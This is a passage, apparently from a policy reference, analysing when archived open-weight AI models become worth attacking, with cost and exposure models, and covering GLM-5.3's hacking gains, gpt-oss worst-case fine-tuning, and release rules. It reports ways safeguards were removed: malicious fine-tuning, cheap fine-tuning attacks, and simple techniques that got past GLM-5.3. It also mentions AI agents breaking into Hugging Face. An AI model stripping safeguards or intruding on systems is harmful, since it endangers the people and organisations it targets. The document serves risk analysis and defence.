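| ExploitBench | Progress towards exploiting vulnerabilities (average score, %) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Exploitation tasks solved, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long tasks at a computer's command line (%) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to The Decoder, it measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score, but the best closed model on Z.ai's list scored 78.0.

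Z.ai says the cyber skills grew faster than it expected as it increased post-training. If the developer could not predict this, outside testers were even less likely to. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. That judgement may have been correct for GLM-5.2 as released, but it did not show how much more the same base model could learn to do.

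Differences in set-up could account for part of the improvement, because Z.ai's notes on the three cyber tests describe how it ran GLM-5.3 but not how it ran GLM-5.2. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 led all open models on its cyber index, which suggests that at least some of the gain is real.

### Could an outsider have done the same?

Z.ai's model card does not state how much compute the post-training took, so nobody can calculate what it would cost to repeat. An outsider would have had a good starting point, because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.2 itself, but the model card says only that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model. If Z.ai started from that base model, an outsider starting from GLM-5.2 would not have repeated exactly the same training.

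Some of the software is public too. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai built its training system on two open-source tools. One of them speeds up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The practice tasks would be harder to reproduce. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying it designed them to resemble "real units of expert work", which suggests a large collection that took time to build.

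The model's size is another obstacle. The toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight H100 processors, and GLM-5.3 has more than twice that many. A well-funded company or a state could plausibly have done this work in 2026, but a hobbyist could not.

That could change while a copy sits in storage. Hardware gets cheaper, and AI systems are getting better at training other models. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve another model through post-training. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 on it and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8. In a few years an attacker might have such an agent do much of the engineering, using training methods invented after the old model came out.

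Because training methods improve, a test at release may not show the most that a model's weights can ever do. A model that falls just short of some dangerous ability in 2026 could reach it with further training in 2030. But better methods are a weaker reason for an attacker to return to an old model, because they also improve new ones. For example, nobody has to repeat Z.ai's work on GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.3 is free to download.

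### When later models are restricted

An old model is much harder to replace if its successors lack the ability an attacker wants. Image generators are a partial example. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, an open model that turns text into pictures, after filtering most nudity out of the training images. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Copies of version 1.5 remained available even after its publisher deleted the original page in 2024.

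People also stayed with version 1.5 for reasons other than the filter. Version 2 used a different component to interpret text, which made it worse at imitating particular artists. Version 1.5 ran on ordinary graphics cards, and users had built many add-ons for it. They also didn't have to defeat a safeguard in the weights, since the software that blocked explicit pictures was separate and easy to switch off. The case shows that people will keep an unrestricted model when its successor is more restricted, but not that they would wait years to unlock one.

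An archived model would be comparable to stored ciphertext only if nobody could yet extract its hidden knowledge and the model was hard to replace. This could happen if developers switched from suppressing knowledge in their models to filtering it out of the training data. Suppose a developer releases an open model in 2027 with its knowledge of virology suppressed so well that no known attack can recover it, and from 2028 every developer of open models filters virology out of the training data. The 2027 model would then be the most capable open model with that knowledge still in its weights. Anyone who found a way to recover the knowledge in 2031 would have good reason to go back to the four-year-old model, especially if later models had been strictly filtered.

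This depends on nearly all developers acting together, because one capable model without the filter would end the scarcity. Developers show little sign of doing this for hacking skills, since testers met so little resistance from the recent models. Z.ai did take some precautions with GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks for more safety tests. Cornelißen's article *GLM-5.3* says outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. It adds that the licence requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Neither measure stops an individual from downloading the model.

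Hacking skill also seems less likely to become scarce than biological knowledge, because data filtering works best on specialised knowledge. Z.ai's account suggests that hacking skill can develop from general programming training, which developers are unlikely to give up.

### When an old model would be worth attacking

An attacker would have good reason to break an old model's safeguard in year t if two conditions hold:

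A(t) ≥ H(t)

C(t) < N(t) and C(t) < R(t)

A is what the old model can do with the best methods available that year, and H is the level of ability the harm requires. C is the cost of breaking the old safeguard. N is the cost of getting the same ability from a newer model, including breaking its safeguard if it has one. R is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch.

A rises as training methods improve. H may rise quickly for hacking, as defences improve, and slowly for biology. Most old models fail the second condition because N is very low. The company behind GLM-5.2 released a more capable open successor within about two months.

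If every newer open model lacked the ability, N could be very high, and R would set the limit. Suppose a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to train and its safeguard costs $1 million to break. If breaking the safeguard gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and retraining gets 4.2 times cheaper, as in the earlier Evo 2 example, the two costs would meet after about 6.3 years, at roughly $120,000. An attack that first became possible in the fifth year would still make the old copy worth using, but by the eighth year training a new model would be cheaper.

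This limit does not apply if the weights contain a fact that exists nowhere else. That could be a cryptographic key hidden among the parameters, as in Campbell's experiment, or private text the model memorised in training. A more capable model could not supply either, so the old weights would stay valuable for as long as the secret mattered.

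## When should weights be released if later attacks must be expected?

A developer who expects attackers to eventually break a safeguard gains little by simply waiting to release the weights. A delay is more useful if the developer spends it finding new attacks and repairing the safeguard, or if defenders spend it preparing. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in 2025 to test it, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in 2026, although its safeguards proved weak in later tests. No release framework or official position appears to specify how long a safeguard must hold.

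### How much exposure does a delay remove?

The following calculation is this reference's own and uses invented dates. Let R be the release date and B the date when attackers can afford to break the safeguard. Let D be the date when the capability stops adding harm, because defences have improved or other models offer the same ability. Attackers can misuse the capability from R or B, whichever is later, until D:

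exposure = D − max(R, B), or zero if the result is negative

Suppose B is January 2028 and D is January 2030. A release in January 2027 then leads to 24 months of exposure. Delaying the release to July 2027 leaves the exposure at 24 months, because attackers could not have broken the safeguard in those six months. Delaying it to January 2029 cuts the exposure to 12 months.

This example assumes that B doesn't depend on the release, which makes sense if attackers are waiting for cheaper computing. But they may need to study the model itself, and they can't start until they have it. If that work takes a year, B is always a year after R, and each month the release is delayed removes a month of exposure.

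| Release date | Exposure if the safeguard breaks in January 2028 | Exposure if it breaks a year after release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 24 months | 24 months |
| July 2027 | 24 months | 18 months |
| January 2028 | 24 months | 12 months |
| January 2029 | 12 months | None |

A real attack may need both cheaper computing and work on the particular model. If K is the date when methods and computing become good and cheap enough, and w is the time the attacker must spend on this model, then

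B = max(K, R + w)

If K is January 2028 and w is three months, delaying release reduces exposure only by the number of months the release date moves past October 2027. For most published safeguards, K has already passed, because the attacks that beat them used methods that existed when the safeguards came out. Each month of delay in releasing a model with such a safeguard therefore removes a month of exposure.

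Delay also makes honest users wait. Suppose the model does a constant amount of good each month, and a constant amount of harm in each month of exposure. If the safeguard is already breakable, the developer should wait until D if the harm is greater than the good, and release the model immediately if the good is greater. On these assumptions, a delay of a few weeks is never the best choice, so a developer who chooses one needs to improve something in the meantime.

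### What to do with the time

A developer can use a delay before release to improve the safeguard. Suppose a company had finished a model with filtered training data in August 2025 and kept the weights private until March 2026. By then, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues had published their 126-step attack on filtering, and the company could have tried it on the model before anyone else had the weights. If the company had already released the model, it could have used the discovery only to improve a later one.

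Some safeguards are easier to repair than others. Developers apply refusal training and unlearning to a finished model, so they can repeat either one fairly easily. Changing a data filter requires retraining the model from scratch, though a developer could add another safeguard to the existing model instead.

Nobody can schedule the discovery of a new attack. If useful ones appear at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that at least one appears during a delay of t years is

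1 − e^(−λt)

If new attacks appear at an average rate of two a year, there is about a 7% chance that at least one will appear during a two-week delay, and about a 63% chance during a six-month delay. These figures apply only to new kinds of attack. A developer can find many other attacks without waiting, by trying known methods with many different settings, as Hossain and colleagues did in *TamperBench*.

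Defenders can also use the time if they have access to the model. If they can't begin until the weights are public, D moves back along with R and the delay gains them nothing. Staged release gives them a head start. Suppose they need 90 days with a model to find and fix the software flaws it can exploit, and attackers can break its safeguard on the first day. A 14-day head start would reduce the period of exposure from 90 days to 76.

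### gpt-oss and worst-case testing

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in summer 2025 for more safety tests and released the weights that August. Its researchers assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards, and tested what it could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they acted as the attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

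For biology, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The margin could be small. Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Two open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing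 gpt-oss might make open models slightly, but not substantially, more capable in biology.

This kind of test is well suited to the problem of later attacks because it checks whether a model could do serious harm with every safeguard removed, so the result doesn't depend on how long the safeguards last.

But Wallace and colleagues could use only the training methods available in 2025, while someone with a copy of gpt-oss can try those of 2030. GLM-5.3 shows how much an existing base model can improve with further training. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

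A developer could allow for future attack methods by requiring the altered model to fall well short of the dangerous level, not just below it. That would be difficult in biology if the dangerous level is expert performance, because the best models had almost reached it on the laboratory test.

### What did Z.ai's two weeks achieve?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing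 AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the other protections. Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it could not control how people used or modified the published weights.

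Z.ai does not appear to have published what its partners tested, what they found, or what it changed as a result. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the same 84.5% score on the CyberGym hacking test that Axios had reported two weeks earlier. Z.ai may not have repeated the test, but nothing it has published suggests that the review made the model less capable of hacking.

In later tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded versions of Claude, made by their employer, Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed. But the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks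 the company gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Neither team compared the model with the version that existed on 14 August, so the safeguards may have been even weaker before the review.

If attackers could get past the safeguards on the first day, B was no later than R, and the delay removed at most 14 days of exposure. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. By that estimate, defenders already had four to seven months to prepare, and 14 more days adds only about 7% to 12%. The selected partners had some time with the model before attackers could download it, but nobody has published what the partners accomplished.

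### A framework with three zones

The risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in 2026, sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green model's weights without restriction, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards. For a yellow model, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or by offering a hosted service while evaluating the weights. If a model is red, the developer should suspend the release. If a released model later turns out to be red, nobody can recall it, and other organisations have to limit the damage.

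When deciding how to release a model, developers weigh four things together: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They should judge its abilities by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, not by how the released version behaves. Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones because developers can't exclude anyone from using an open model, but they don't say how much lower the thresholds should be.

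The fourth factor makes the timing of release matter. The same model could be too dangerous to release today and acceptable in two years, once hospitals and software companies have better defences. A developer who waited for those defences would need some way to tell when D had arrived.

Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing with malicious fine-tuning necessary before an open release. They also want developers to try other forms of tampering, including compressing the model, removing parts of it, and merging it with another model. Developers should repeat the affected tests after a material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. These are all changes to the developer's own model or plans, and the list doesn't include somebody else discovering a new attack, which might happen during a delay before release.

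The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and says that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its only source for this is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. The statement is evidence of the company's plans but doesn't tell us what the evaluations found.

Tse and colleagues cite *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), by the US company Thinking Machines Lab, to support opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can watch how people use a model at each step. They also cite *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (June 2026), by Paskov and colleagues, for the view that developers need tests designed for open releases, not just the ones they use for closed models.

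The framework does not specify how long a safeguard must hold. It recommends that developers consider whether safety training will survive further training, and that they report the wide uncertainty in their estimates. A developer could follow this advice and still release a model with a safeguard that everyone expected to fail within a year.

### What governments ask for

US pre-release testing mostly excludes open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Officials told American AI companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that the testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources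 say*. Xinhua reported that American open-weight models were also exempt, although the government might review them later if their abilities improved sharply.

The administration had still not published the programme's rules by 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the programme covers. Some officials have considered restricting open weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The government tests some open models after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September, 20 days after anyone could download the weights.

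The European Union has more detailed rules. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of such models are expected under the accompanying code of practice to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they release the weights openly. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes significantly affect the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk.

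Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out a gap in these EU rules. Removing safeguards takes too little computing to reach any threshold for a significant modification, so the rules place most duties on the original developer, who can no longer do anything about the copies.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues cite this as guidance on sharing responsibility for open models. As they describe it, the guidance doesn't set a waiting time before release.

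None of these official positions appears to state how long a safeguard must last. The 30-day period in the American order applies to access before release. A rule for stored copies would have to cover the time from R to D, much as post-quantum deadlines depend on how long data must stay secret.

Such a rule would be very demanding. Suppose a capability will stay dangerous for ten years and the attacker has $10,000. Under the cost model described earlier, breaking the safeguard would have to cost about $290,000 at release if only hardware improves, and about $17 billion if algorithms improve too. A regulator who adopted the second figure would in effect ban open release of any model with that capability. A regulator could instead require developers to state an attacker's budget and an expected date of failure, which would at least let outsiders check the prediction.

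### Would the release make much difference?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues for judging an open model by its marginal risk. If people can already get the same help from other models, a search engine or a textbook, withholding the weights prevents little harm. In that case, D in the exposure calculation has already passed, and delaying release only deprives honest users of the model.

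Cornelißen similarly argues that the release of GLM-5.3 helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. But Fasano and colleagues found that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude. Even a cheap, highly capable commercial model doesn't give an attacker the same help if its safeguards hold.

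The answer also depends on which model the developer uses for comparison. In Z.ai's own ExploitGym tests, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 tasks within six hours. That was nearly twice the 70 solved by Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot had released in July, but less than half the 293 solved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed model. A developer can therefore make the marginal risk look large or small by choosing the comparison, and Zhang notes that researchers often find it difficult to agree on one.

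Small increases in risk also add up. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5% over the previous level, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers review the cumulative trend.

Even an accurate risk assessment at release could understate the eventual risk from copies that people keep for years. A developer normally measures marginal risk at release, when similar models may be easy to find. If later developers filter their training data, as in the earlier virology example, the old model's marginal risk rises even though its weights haven't changed.

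### Do defenders need the weights sooner?

Defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. According to Axios, it used GLM-5.2 instead. Cornelißen describes an open-source developer who asked a commercial model to analyse a vulnerability in his own software and was refused. Open weights also let an organisation examine sensitive systems without sending data to an outside company. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, agree that its abilities can help defenders.

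A developer can meet part of this need before publishing the weights. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders in April 2026 without releasing it generally. Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had about five months before an open model with similar skills appeared, while Z.ai's partners had a two-week head start. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, who could benefit without having the weights.

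These programmes reach only the people the developer chooses. A large software company is likely to qualify, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains an obscure program may not. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. Z.ai says its models had found more than 2,400 flaws by the day it announced GLM-5.3, but that count is a poor measure of how many computers are safer.

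Attackers benefit from a public release too, and they need only one unfixed flaw. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected AI to favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least for a while. That supports giving defenders early access, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights forever. Once the defenders with access have fixed what they can, those without it gain nothing from further delay unless somebody shares the results with them.

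### Could restrictions push people elsewhere?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may move risky activity out of sight. Few countries can train advanced models. One study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised processors used for AI. For many other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to run and adapt a capable model without depending on a foreign service. If they lose access, he expects them to turn to informal channels, foreign providers and unmonitored copies.

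His evidence comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced processors between October 2024 and May 2025, despite export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Neither example shows what people would do if a developer delayed releasing its weights by six months.

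Gomes also notes that closed models are vulnerable to fine-tuning. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Restricting downloads would not have stopped them. But a company that hosts its model can at least change or close the service once it learns of the attack.

Gomes instead proposes hardware controls, such as chips that can prove what they are running and limit unapproved work. These could allow wide distribution with some supervision, and in principle they could still restrict an old copy after release. He acknowledges that attackers could keep using older chips without the controls. A developer can't count on such a system when deciding whether to publish weights this year.

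His argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a staged release, which gives people supervised access while they wait. It also exposes a weakness in any delay by a single company. If a rival publishes an equally capable model with weak safeguards during the wait, attackers can use that model instead, and the rest of the delay doesn't protect anyone from the capabilities the two models share.
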